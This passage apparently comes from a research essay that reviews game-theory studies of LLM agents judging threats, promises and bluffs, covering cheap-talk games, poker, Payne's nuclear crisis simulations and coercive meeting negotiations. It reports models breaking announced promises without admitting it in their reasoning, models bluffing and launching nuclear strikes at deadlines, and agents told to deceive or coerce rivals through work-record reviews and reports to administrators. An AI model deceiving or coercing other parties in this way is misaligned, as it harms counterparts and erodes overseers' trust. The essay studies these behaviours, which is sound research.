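If threats work the same way, a bare threat from an agent running on GPT-5 would be very weak evidence of what the agent will do, while one from Qwen3-30B might be good evidence. But the 56.6% figure covers announcements that the researchers assigned, not promises that the models chose to make. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including foolish ones that no player would volunteer. They expect models to break their own promises too, but left that to future work. The prompts also told the models to maximize their own payout, and with only one round, the models had no reputation to protect.

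A model's written reasoning often did not reveal that it was breaking its announcement. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the explanations behind 20,428 broken announcements for awareness of the breach. For most of the models, the majority of explanations did not acknowledge it. A target that searched a threatener's reasoning for an intention to deceive could therefore find none even when the threat was empty.

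### Do receivers discount costless messages?

Shi and colleagues' results for another game, the volunteer's dilemma, partly show how far models believe one another, though they did not set out to measure this. If at least one player volunteers, volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. The published rates imply that in groups of three to five, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash always made the choice that pays best if everybody else keeps their word.

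When all three players in a group have announced that they will volunteer, GPT-5 mini backs out and leaves the job to the other two. This risks $5 to gain $1, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that at least one of the others follows through is above five in six, or about 83%. But the other two have the same reason to back out. Three copies of GPT-5 mini in this position would all do so, and each would lose $5. The model had the payoffs it needed to work this out, but it relied on the other players' promises to volunteer while breaking its own.

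Smaller models also respond to messages that, in theory, they should ignore. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played four repeated games, with or without exchanging a one-sentence message before each round. Messages raised the rate of the cooperative action by at least 18 percentage points in every game, including the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player always does better in a given round by breaking a promise to cooperate. The models also mostly became steadier, changing their action between rounds 19% of the time with messages, compared with 64% without.

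That steadiness makes the result hard to interpret as trust. Without messages, two of the four models, Qwen and Granite, changed their action more than 90% of the time, usually alternating every round. A message may have made the model that wrote it act more steadily, as well as influencing the model that read it.

Chupilkin's security game is a clearer case of messages appearing to persuade when they can't have done so. When the agents could post public messages, the share of games ending in an attack fell from 65% to 42.5%. But each agent saw the other's messages only from the following period on. The 80 games with messages had 34 attacks, which came after an average of 0.03 peaceful periods. That is one peaceful period in total, so 33 of the attacks came in the first period, before either agent had read the other's messages.

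The messages also had almost no room to prevent later attacks, which were rare even without them. Without messages, 29 games survived the first period and only one of those later ended in an attack. With messages, 47 survived and again only one did. The prospect of communicating seems to have made agents less likely to strike first, but that is not evidence that they believed what they read. Some messages openly asserted dominance or argued for striking first, and the overall conflict rate cannot show whether receivers took those seriously.

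The best evidence on receivers comes from *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), in which El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou planted a liar among four players in a stag hunt. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the others do, and a player who hunts the stag while anyone else hunts a hare gets nothing. Before each of five rounds, every player broadcast one word. The planted player always said "stag" and then hunted a hare. In a milder version, it hunted a hare only half the time.

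The table shows how often the other players, or all four when there was no liar, hunted the stag.

| Round | No planted liar | Liar in every round | Liar about half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 2 | 91% | 43% | 62% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% | 50% |
| 4 | 86% | 27% | 48% |
| 5 | 85% | 38% | 48% |

Believing the messages in the first round was reasonable, since a hare hunter gains nothing by luring others to the stag and so has no obvious reason to lie. Hunting the stag is the better choice if the chance that all three others will join in is above 30%. After a few rounds with a player who has lied every time, that chance is close to zero, yet in the last round the other players still chose the stag more than a third of the time. Continuing to hunt the stag made more sense with the player who lied half the time, if the other two were reliable.

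The models differed sharply, which the average does not show. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually stopped hunting the stag permanently after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama mostly kept hunting it. Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points a round, and Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o also switched permanently in the four-player games, though GPT-4o did so in fewer than half its trials in larger groups. Mixtral and Claude mentioned detecting a betrayal in about 90% of their explanations, compared with about 20% for Qwen and Llama, whose explanations contained many appeals to coordinate.

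Most models in Affonso's study also responded strongly to what the other player had just done. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and 5% after it defected. Llama 3.3 70B, which El Mir and colleagues also used, cooperated more often after defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%), a pattern that would make an agent easy to bully.

El Mir and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of a player breaking its word from the effect of it hunting hare. None of the conditions included a player who announced "hare" and then hunted one, which would also have ruined the stag hunt. A target that stops cooperating after the other player hunts hare is responding to that act, and might have done the same without any messages.

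Distrust also depended on the wording of the prompt. In another part of the experiment, with no liar present, each player saw messages from only two of the other three. When the prompt mentioned this restriction, all four players hunted the stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers imposed the same restriction without mentioning it, all four hunted the stag in every round. The second prompt also left out the number of players, so the mention of the restriction was not the only difference between the two. Still, the players became suspicious without any evidence that anyone had lied, which is a bad sign for an agent that needs to tell one threatener from another.

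Costless messages can be useful when both sides lose if they fail to agree. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents buy from a shared stock of resources, and both get nothing if their combined orders exceed the supply. The paper reports that conversation raised their joint earnings from 18% to 63% of the maximum when their goals conflicted most. Those averages cover all kinds of messages, so they do not show whether an agent gave way when its partner vowed to take everything.

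On the whole, these models don't reliably discount messages that the sender has no incentive to honor. Many stop cooperating after a betrayal, so they respond better to a sender's past behavior than to its incentives. This evidence is about promises and offers of cooperation, though, and models might treat threats with more or less suspicion.

### Poker and liar's dice

Poker and liar's dice look like better tests, since players in both games have to decide whether an opponent is bluffing. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five public ones. After a bet, the other players must call (match the bet) or fold and give up the pot. If someone calls to the end, the remaining players show their cards and the best hand wins. Folding is like conceding to a threat, and calling is like refusing to concede.

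Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, had seven models play 1,000 hands against one another and scored them on nine abilities. One of these scores covers bluffing. It counts a bet as a bluff if the player made it after the first public cards appeared, with an estimated chance of winning below 35%. The score is

0.40 × success + 0.25 × intent + 0.20 × setting + 0.15 × calling.

Success is the share of bluffs that made every opponent fold. Intent is the share in which another model judged from the player's written reasoning that the player knew its hand was weak. Setting is the share made when the public cards suited a bluff. So 85% of the score measures making bluffs, and only the last term concerns calling them.

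Even that term does not measure whether the player called correctly, because it leaves out whether the opponent was bluffing. It is half the share of the player's calls made with a weak hand, divided by how often the player bluffs. A player that calls recklessly with weak hands can therefore score as well as one that has spotted a bluff.

Grok 4 had the highest bluffing score, 0.83. It made six bluffs, all intentional. Four succeeded, and five fit the public cards. Its calling term was 0.955, which added 0.14 to the total. Six bluffs is a very small sample, and the researchers ask for at least 20 before treating a score as fully reliable.

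A separate score is meant to measure how well models read their opponents. Half of it reflects how differently a model plays against different opponents. The other half comes from judges who rate how specifically the model's reasoning describes an opponent's habits and adjusts to them. Grok 4 again scored highest, with only 0.46 out of 1. The judges did not see the opponent's cards, so they could give full marks to a detailed reading that was completely wrong.

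Chip winnings don't directly measure how well a model detects bluffs, because they depend on everything a player does. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips, about 15,700, but ranked fifth on the average of the nine abilities. A direct measure would be the share of bluffs that a model calls minus the share of strong bets that it calls. This would correspond to discrimination between threats, with the sign reversed because a good player calls bluffs and folds to strong hands.

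In liar's dice, two players roll their dice in secret, then take turns either raising a claim about how many of their combined dice show a certain face or calling the other a liar. A challenge exposes all the dice. If the claim was false, the player who made it loses, and otherwise the challenger does. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a small version with two three-sided dice per player. The opponents played in six styles, including one that bluffed often, one that was honest and one that rarely challenged.

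The SAGE method helps a language model play such games by giving it a recommended move from a near-equilibrium strategy (one that is hard for any opponent to exploit), a running estimate of the opponent's style, and suggestions from similar earlier games. The table compares SAGE with simpler versions.

| Player | Games won | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 60.8% | 0.217 |
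| With an estimate of the opponent's style | 60.0% | 0.200 |
| With the recommended move | 69.8% | 0.394 |
| Equilibrium strategy, no language model | 68.3% | 0.367 |
| SAGE | 74.7% | 0.494 |

The model alone won more than it lost, but did worse than a strategy that ignores who the opponent is. Giving it an estimate of the opponent's style did not help by itself, possibly in part because the estimates were unstable in this game and consistently misclassified the cautious style as random play. These results also mix two skills, since a player can win by making good claims as well as by challenging false ones.

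Chen and colleagues found a more basic weakness when they tested models on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. When a model was asked how likely an opponent was to make a particular move, its answers for the same situation could range from 10% to 90%. The packaging company in the earlier example should pay when the chance of harm is above 30%, so an agent whose estimates vary that much would sometimes pay and sometimes refuse on the same evidence.

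### Bluffing about strength and bluffing about will

Even a model that detected poker bluffs perfectly might be bad at spotting empty threats. A poker bluff misstates the strength of a hand, while an empty threat often misstates willingness to act. Poker players already hold their private cards when they bet, and if someone calls to the end, the rules require a showdown whether or not the bluffer wants one. But when the packaging company refuses to pay, the supplier still has to decide whether to spend its money on a smear campaign.

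Detecting the two kinds of bluff therefore requires different evidence. A poker player can use the known contents of the deck and the opponent's betting, and calling a bet doesn't change the cards. A threatened agent has to predict what the threatener will want after a refusal, when it may no longer be able to get what it demanded. The refusal itself can change what the threatener wants, by making it angry or putting its reputation at stake.

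Poker also differs from threats in what the honest party wants. A poker player with a strong hand usually hopes for a call, because it brings in more money, and may bet low to look weak. Someone who makes a credible threat normally prefers that the target give in, so sincere threateners and bluffers both want to look determined. An agent therefore can't judge threats by what it has learned about how poker players with strong hands bet.

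The skills of playing poker and judging threats overlap most when the threatener is lying about its capacity, for example by claiming to hold stolen files that it doesn't have. A good poker player might be suspicious for the right reasons, because this is a bluff about hidden strength. But unlike a poker player whose bet is called, the threatener doesn't have to show the files when the target refuses. If nothing happens, the target may never learn whether the threatener had no files or lost interest.

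Looking for hidden weakness doesn't help when the threatener is known to be able to act. Every threatener in Dufwenberg and colleagues' deterrence game could punish, but without messages, few did so when punishing cost $5. To test whether skill at detecting bluffs about strength carries over to bluffs about willingness to act, an experimenter could give the same model two sets of games with the same payoffs and the same share of bluffs. In one set, the threatener's strength would be hidden, and harm would follow automatically if the threatener was strong. In the other, everyone would know the threatener's strength, and the threatener would choose whether to act.

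## Simulated crises and repeated threats

A target can judge a threat by the threatener's track record only if it has seen what followed earlier threats. Oesterheld and colleagues asked models for only one decision in each of their 101 cases. In Chupilkin's security game, the first attack ended play, so no agent dealt again with a rival that had attacked it. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gave models much more history to learn from. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

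On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and rated its rival's credibility, then forecast the rival's next action. It then issued a public signal of what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The options formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne scored the steps from −95 to 1000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

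A model could judge a rival by a list of its signals and actions over the last five turns. If the rival had taken nuclear action far beyond its signal, that event remained visible for longer and faded gradually. According to the fuller of two descriptions of a turn, a model saw its rival's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. If that is correct, a model learned whether an immediate signal was honest as soon as it saw the signal. It had to decide whether to trust a rival before finding out only when the rival made a conditional threat about later turns.

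### Credibility ratings and actual behavior

Each model rated its rival's immediate credibility (whether its recent actions matched its signals) and its resolve (whether it followed through over a longer period). The table compares the ratings each model received with its actual behavior. An action counts as matching a signal if it fell within 50 points of it.

| Model | Rated highly credible (immediate) | Rated highly credible (resolve) | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
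|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 46% | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 51% | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 26% | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Gemini was the least consistent model and got the worst ratings, so rivals seem to have noticed its behavior. With only three models, though, the same one would come last on both measures a third of the time by chance.

Claude and GPT-5.2 got nearly the same ratings for immediate credibility, but their actions differed from their signals in opposite directions. Claude more often did something worse than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 more often did something milder. A single credibility score doesn't show this difference, even though a target should prepare for more than Claude announces and less than GPT-5.2 announces.

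The 50-point margin also favors cautious players such as GPT-5.2, which spent most of its turns near the bottom of the ladder. The steps from formal diplomatic protests to border incursions span only 47 points, so a state that announced a protest and carried out an incursion would count as honest. At the top of the ladder, neighboring steps are 50 to 150 points apart, and a deviation of even one step counts as a mismatch.

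The resolve rating is harder to interpret because Payne describes it in one place as following through on conditional threats and in another as following through on stated objectives. Under the second definition, a state that promises restraint and keeps its promise earns a high rating. Payne believes this happened to GPT-5.2, whose rivals escalated because they trusted it to hold back. A high resolve rating therefore cannot be used as an estimate of p, the chance that the threatened harm follows a refusal.

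The best evidence that ratings followed behavior comes from comparing nine games with no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit with 12 games that had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in the deadline games, where its average action rose from 78 points to 200. Rivals rated its resolve highly credible 67% of the time in those games, up from 43%. Claude and Gemini changed their average actions little, and the share of highly credible ratings barely moved for Claude (46% to 47%) and fell for Gemini (31% to 23%). This suggests that rivals were responding to GPT-5.2 and not just expecting more resolve from every model because the deadline scenarios had higher stakes, such as the destruction of the government.

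Payne also concludes more broadly that high credibility on both sides speeds up conflict, based on the games that models played against themselves. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear action by turn four and finished the game by turn seven. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and took nuclear action on the first turn. Three games with such inconsistent results can't support a general rule.

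Payne also reports that when Claude's action was above 500 points, it had gone beyond its signal 60% of the time and fallen short of it 0% of the time. Claude could still have bluffed at high stakes, because these figures sort the turns by what it did rather than what it announced. If Claude had threatened to destroy cities and then sent in ground troops, the turn would count among the low-level actions, where Claude fell short of its signal 13% of the time. A target needs the turns sorted by announcement, because the announcement is all it has when it decides.

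### Conditional threats

Payne also counted 285 conditional threats, in which a model said it would do one thing if its rival did another. On the next turn, the rival de-escalated after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, which leaves 10 for Gemini. Rivals de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's.

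The 27% can't be interpreted without knowing how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, which Payne does not report. The nearest figure is that rivals de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. For actions at or above a limited nuclear strike, the rate is 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix table. None of these rates is a baseline, because many of the actions were themselves threats.

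Rivals would sometimes have escalated and sometimes de-escalated without any threats. A model is also more likely to issue a threat just after its rival has acted unusually aggressively, when the rival's next move would probably be milder anyway. The threats helped if rivals de-escalated after 15% of comparable turns without a threat, but backfired if they did so after 40%. The 208 failures don't show that threats provoked escalation either, because they include cases in which the rival repeated its last action.

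The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude is more useful because both made threats under the same rules. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with comparable action, while Claude's actions stayed closer to its words, but gives no follow-through rate for either. If this description is right, rivals yielded to Claude's mostly credible threats and GPT-5.2's mostly empty ones at rates only 2 percentage points apart. Claude made 34 threats, which is too few to be sure that the rates are this close. Even if each threat were an independent test, the rate at which rivals yielded to Claude could be anywhere from about 17% to 46%.

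Payne thinks the difference affected what rivals believed, because they learned from GPT-5.2's record to discount its threats. Some of the written explanations support this. Claude called GPT-5.2's side "systematic bluffers" after that side had twice failed to act on nuclear signals. The ratings support it much less. In games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 was most restrained, rivals rated its resolve highly credible 43% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude. Over all the games, GPT-5.2 had a higher rating than Claude.

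No model chose any of the eight steps that would have conceded something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest choice any model made was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of actions. Models de-escalated only by attacking less. Because no model conceded to any threat, the study tests what models believe about threats better than it tests whether they concede to credible threats and resist bluffs.

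Payne suggests that models may learn to escalate more easily than to capitulate during training, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game's rules gave them little reason to concede. The side that chose the higher step gained territory, so conceding meant losing ground, and the threatener could still attack. A target should refuse even a fully credible threat when harm is about as likely after conceding as after refusing.

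Training data may contribute too. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down. They add that governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model that learned from such public statements might be expected to take nuclear threats too seriously, but Payne's models often did not take them seriously enough. This account therefore explains the models' own aggression better than it explains their judgments of others.

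The prompt can also change how readily a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day wargame among eight nations, all played by Mistral-7B, a small model. Having the model write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random reduced the score by 48%. They tested only this model, with ten runs per condition, but the size of the prompt's effect suggests that a different prompt might have led Payne's models to make some concessions.

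### Failure at the deadline

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Payne describes four deadline games in which a rival badly underestimated GPT-5.2. The numbers in brackets are scores on the ladder.

| Scenario and rival | Turn | Rival's forecast | What GPT-5.2 chose | What the accident rule made of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource race, Claude | 15 of 15 | Major conventional operations (80) | Limited nuclear strike (450) | No change reported |
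| Standoff, Claude | 11 of 12 | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat to destroy major cities (850) | No change reported |
| Regime survival, Gemini | 19 of 20 | All-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | Strategic nuclear war (1000) |
| First strike, Gemini | 5 of 15 | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) | Strategic nuclear war (1000) |

In the regime survival game, GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took. On turn 18, for example, it signaled a nuclear threat but carried out a conventional assault. Gemini correctly identified this pattern and forecast that GPT-5.2 would again stay below the nuclear threshold, but on turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. In the standoff, Claude was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve.

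In the resource race, by contrast, GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it signaled for five turns in a row, always with conventional forces. Claude expected a sixth such turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike on the last turn. Rivals wrongly expected past behavior to continue, whether the record showed bluffing or honest restraint.

In each case, the record was accurate but came from turns when GPT-5.2 had more time. A nuclear strike early in a game invites retaliation on the following turns, but a strike on the last turn avoids that risk because the rival has no further move. The deadline also raised the benefit of striking in the resource race, where the side holding more territory at the end won everything, so a losing side had nothing to gain by waiting. GPT-5.2's stated reason was that it was behind and had no future turn in which to recover.

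In the chain-store game, the store's threat is less believable at the end, because there are no later competitors to deter. But a target can't assume that threats always become less or more credible toward the end of a game, so it has to work out what this threatener would lose by carrying out the threat on this turn.

The rivals had the information they needed to address this question, and they raised the right considerations but gave them too little weight. In the standoff, Claude wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, yet it forecast only a demonstration. In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that repeated false alarms might hide preparations for a real attack, but then forecast another threat.

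These four cases don't show how common such failures were. Over the whole tournament, Claude's forecasts fell at least 200 points short of the rival's action about 6% of the time and Gemini's about 8%, or roughly 25 forecasts in total. Payne does not give a separate rate for the last turns before a deadline.

#### The accident rule

Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would move it one to three steps up the ladder. The model was told that this was an accident, but its rival saw only the result. These accidents happened 46 times, across 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival about any of them.

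The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes this rule because it could only cause escalation. The rule produced two of the three strategic nuclear wars, both attributed to GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on turn four of a first-strike game.

Separating GPT-5.2's choices from accidents changes how bad its rivals' forecasts look. In the first-strike game, Gemini forecast a threat, and GPT-5.2 chose a threat, though a much graver one. The accident rule turned it into an attack, which Gemini could not have predicted from GPT-5.2's earlier statements or actions. This happened a third of the way to the deadline, so it is weak evidence about last-minute behavior. In the regime survival game, the forecast was wrong even without the accident, because GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. But it had signaled exactly those strikes. Payne lists the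 turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000. That looks like deception, but the accident caused the whole difference.

Accidents probably distorted the consistency figures as well. The published rates imply that models went beyond their signals about 105 times. If Payne calculated those rates from the final actions, as the listing for turn 19 suggests, up to 46 of these cases could have been accidents. Accidents also distorted the records that rivals saw, where an accidental nuclear escalation could stay on the list of betrayals for ten turns or more.

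### Sample size and later crisis studies

Twenty-one games are too few to settle most of these questions, as Payne acknowledges, and each pair of models usually met only once in a given scenario. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. They asked each question five times, with the answers in random order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. A 20-turn game contains 40 such choices, each depending on the ones before, so a second run of the same game could easily go differently.

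The models are also old, and newer versions have replaced them, as Payne expected would happen soon. According to Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), Payne did not use the companies' top models even at the time, and the scenarios were extreme, with governments often facing a first strike or annihilation.

A later experiment is directly relevant to GPT-5.2's behavior at deadlines. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a script of nine rounds of an escalating conflict and asked them to choose only the move for the tenth and last round. Each model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, so it could launch without any risk of retaliation. In English, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs in each of three conditions, whether its side was losing, level with its opponent or already certain to win.

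Payne argues that GPT-5.2 holds back until it faces certain defeat. Touchent's result suggests that the absence of any later punishment may be enough for it to attack, even when it isn't facing defeat. If so, a rival that watched only for signs of desperation would miss some attacks. The evidence is indirect, because Touchent presented the conflict as a board game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and never tested an earlier round in which the other side could still respond.

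Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, launched in 97% of runs when losing, 93% when level and 40% when already winning, so its decision depended partly on whether it needed to attack. It also depended on language, as the rate in the level scenario fell from 93% to 17% when the same prompt was in Japanese. A target with a perfect record of the model's behavior in English would have badly overestimated how likely it was to carry out its threats in Japanese.

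Other models escalate without lying much. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated crisis over Greenland's sovereignty. When the prompt framed the situation as coercion, the escalation rate rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. In one game, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score in the study's archive, although the researchers detected few lies. Such a player would have reassured an agent that judges danger by how often a rival has deceived it, and GPT-5.2's honest conventional attacks in the resource race might have done the same.

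### A scripted threatener

In Payne's games, a rival's record changed along with its position, its stakes and the time remaining. A cleaner test would replace the rival with a script. Suppose one supplier repeatedly demands $30,000 from the packaging company's purchasing agent and threatens to do $100,000 of harm if the agent refuses. The script carries out the threat after a fixed share of refusals, chosen at random, and never after a payment. The supplier's capacity and the cost of carrying out the threat stay the same, so the agent can use only the supplier's record to predict what it will do.

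The experimenter can then compare the agent with a Bayesian observer, an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The observer begins with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every follow-through rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After s executions in n refused threats, its estimate of the chance that the supplier will carry out the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

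This estimate is the ordinary fraction with one imaginary execution and one imaginary failure added, which keeps the observer from making extreme estimates from little evidence. The agent should pay when the estimate is above 0.3.

| Executions in refused threats | Estimate | Average cost of refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 1/2, or 50% | $50,000 | Pay |
| 0 of 1 | 1/3, or 33% | $33,333 | Pay |
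| 0 of 2 | 1/4, or 25% | $25,000 | Refuse |
| 1 of 5 | 2/7, or 29% | $28,571 | Refuse |
| 2 of 5 | 3/7, or 43% | $42,857 | Pay |
| 10 of 50 | 11/52, or 21% | $21,154 | Refuse |

A record of one threat carried out in five falls just below the threshold, so the agent should refuse, but if two were carried out it should pay. Comparing the agent's choices on these two records is therefore a sensitive test of whether it uses the evidence. Paying after one in five is only a small mistake, however, because it costs an average of $1,429 more than refusing. The experiment should also include records far from the threshold, where mistakes are expensive.

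Changing the demand can reveal how the agent reasons. If the supplier asks for $25,000, the threshold falls to 0.25. The observer then pays if the supplier has carried out one of five threats but refuses if it has carried out ten of 50, because the longer record makes the observer more confident that the true rate is low. An agent that only calculates the percentage gets 20% in both cases and refuses each time.

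If the agent gives in to a threat, it doesn't learn whether the supplier would have carried it out, so the script should show how the supplier treated other customers who refused. Otherwise the agent might refuse just to find out what the supplier will do, regardless of whether the threat seems credible. The agent's own decisions should stay private because, in *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar, 2026), a concession that others can see weakens the bargainer in all its other negotiations, which could justify refusing even a credible threat.

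*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had models play a game in which the best strategy is to choose at random, against two scripted opponents that followed simple, predictable patterns. On average, the models won 4.5 more rounds than one opponent and 6.4 fewer than the other. Because success against one opponent did not carry over to the other, a test of threats should include opponents that follow through at several different rates.

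Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked more closely at where such play goes wrong. In one of their games, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss repeatedly faced an opponent that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained probes, which are simple statistical tools, to estimate those probabilities from the model's internal activity. These internal estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked, but they gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds, and over a long game they drifted away from the results of Bayesian updating.

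This bias is easy to check for with a scripted threatener. If the threatener follows through at a fixed rate, the order of past events carries no information, so the observer gives the same answer whether the one threat that was carried out came first, third or fifth. An agent that pays only when the latest threat was carried out is giving that event too much weight.

Sobotka and colleagues also found that models often didn't act on the estimates they seemed to hold internally. Choosing the best action for those estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. This was partly because the models tended to pick certain answer letters, whatever the letters stood for. An experimenter should therefore shuffle the labels for paying and refusing, and record the agent's probability estimate separately from its decision. Asking for an estimate first may change the decision, so the experimenter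 should ask only for the decision in some runs.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could follow its belief about whether a threat is credible as that belief forms. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used such access to track a model's belief about its opponent after each sentence of its reasoning. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five fixed types of opponent. In one game, the probability that it would defect jumped after it worked out that its opponent always cooperated. The same method could show whether a threatened agent decides that a supplier is bluffing before it refuses, or refuses for some other reason.

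#### Changing the rate midway

The second half of the test would address the failure in Payne's deadline games. Suppose the supplier carries out 4 of its first 20 refused threats, and the script then raises its rate from 20% to 80% without notice. An observer that assumes the rate never changes will adjust slowly, because it gives old threats as much weight as new ones. A second observer could know that the rate is always either 20% or 80%, be certain that it has been 20% so far, and assume a 5% chance before each new threat that it has risen. The table shows what each observer would expect next if the supplier carried out every threat after the change.

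| Executions since the change | Observer that assumes a fixed rate | Observer that allows for a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 23% |
| 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 29% | 53% |
| 3 | 32% | 70% |

The first observer starts paying after the supplier carries out three threats, and the second after one. The second will sometimes pay when the supplier's rate hasn't changed, because a supplier with a 20% rate still carries out a threat now and then. But paying a supplier whose true rate is 20% wastes $10,000 on average, while refusing one whose rate is 80% wastes $50,000.

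An agent could also adapt quickly by looking only at the last five threats, the span that Payne's list of signals and actions covered. But if a supplier carries out threats at a steady 20% rate, it will carry out two or more in 26% of five-threat spans, and the agent would then pay when it should refuse.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) has already tested a change of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma, using opponents that switched strategy once. The best model adapted faster than the ten human participants, though the people cooperated more in the long run. This suggests that models can detect a change in an opponent's strategy after the opponent behaves differently.

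GPT-5.2's rivals had no such chance, because the first sign of the change was the attack that beat them. To test for that failure, the experimenter would keep the supplier's record the same and openly change its incentives. In one version, the supplier has carried out few of its threats while depending on the company's orders, and the agent then learns that the contract ends tomorrow. The supplier will soon have no more orders to lose, so the agent should raise its estimate that the next threat is credible before it sees the supplier carry out another one. In the opposite version, the supplier has carried out most of its threats to impress other customers, and the agent should lower its estimate when it learns that the supplier is about to leave the industry.

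To know how much the estimates should change, the experimenter would have to script the effect of incentives, for example by having suppliers carry out 20% of their threats during a contract and 80% after it ends. The agent could see how several other suppliers behaved before and after their contracts ended, and then face a new supplier on the last day of its contract. The agent would refuse to pay if it counted only how often this supplier had carried out its threats, but would pay if it had learned that suppliers carry out more of them after their contracts end.

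## Threats from agents able to carry them out

The purchasing agent in the packaging example has to guess whether the supplier could fund a smear campaign. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave one agent working tools for hurting another, then had the two negotiate over a meeting time.

### A negotiation over one hour

Two assistants, each working for a different team leader, have to book a one-hour meeting in one of eight slots. Each assistant sees only its own leader's calendar. Each leader prefers a slot when the other is already busy, so an assistant that wins its leader's preferred slot makes the other leader give up a booked hour. There is always exactly one slot that is a fair compromise and acceptable to both. In one example, one leader wants 11:00, the other wants 13:00, and both would accept 9:00.

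In the baseline condition, both assistants represented their leaders honestly. In the other conditions, the researchers told one assistant to get its preferred slot by argument, by deception or by coercion. The coercing assistant (the threatener) had two tools to use against the other assistant (the target). One put a permanent review on the work record of the target's leader, where managers would see it. The other reported the target itself to the administrators of the organisation's agents, who could suspend it. Six models played the threatener and three played the target, making 18 pairs.

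The first assistant scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another acceptable slot, and 0 for a busy slot or no meeting.

| Condition | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.511 |
| Argument | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| Deception | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coercion | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Threateners got their preferred slot about 20 times as often as honest negotiators, but their average score was hardly higher because they gave up a nearly certain compromise worth 0.5. A threatener that never budges scores 1 if the target gives in and 0 otherwise, so it does better than compromising only when the target gives in more than half the time. Gemma 4 31B gave in 79% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in 13% of the time, and 83% of its negotiations ended without a deal,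 so threateners would have scored far higher against it by accepting the compromise.

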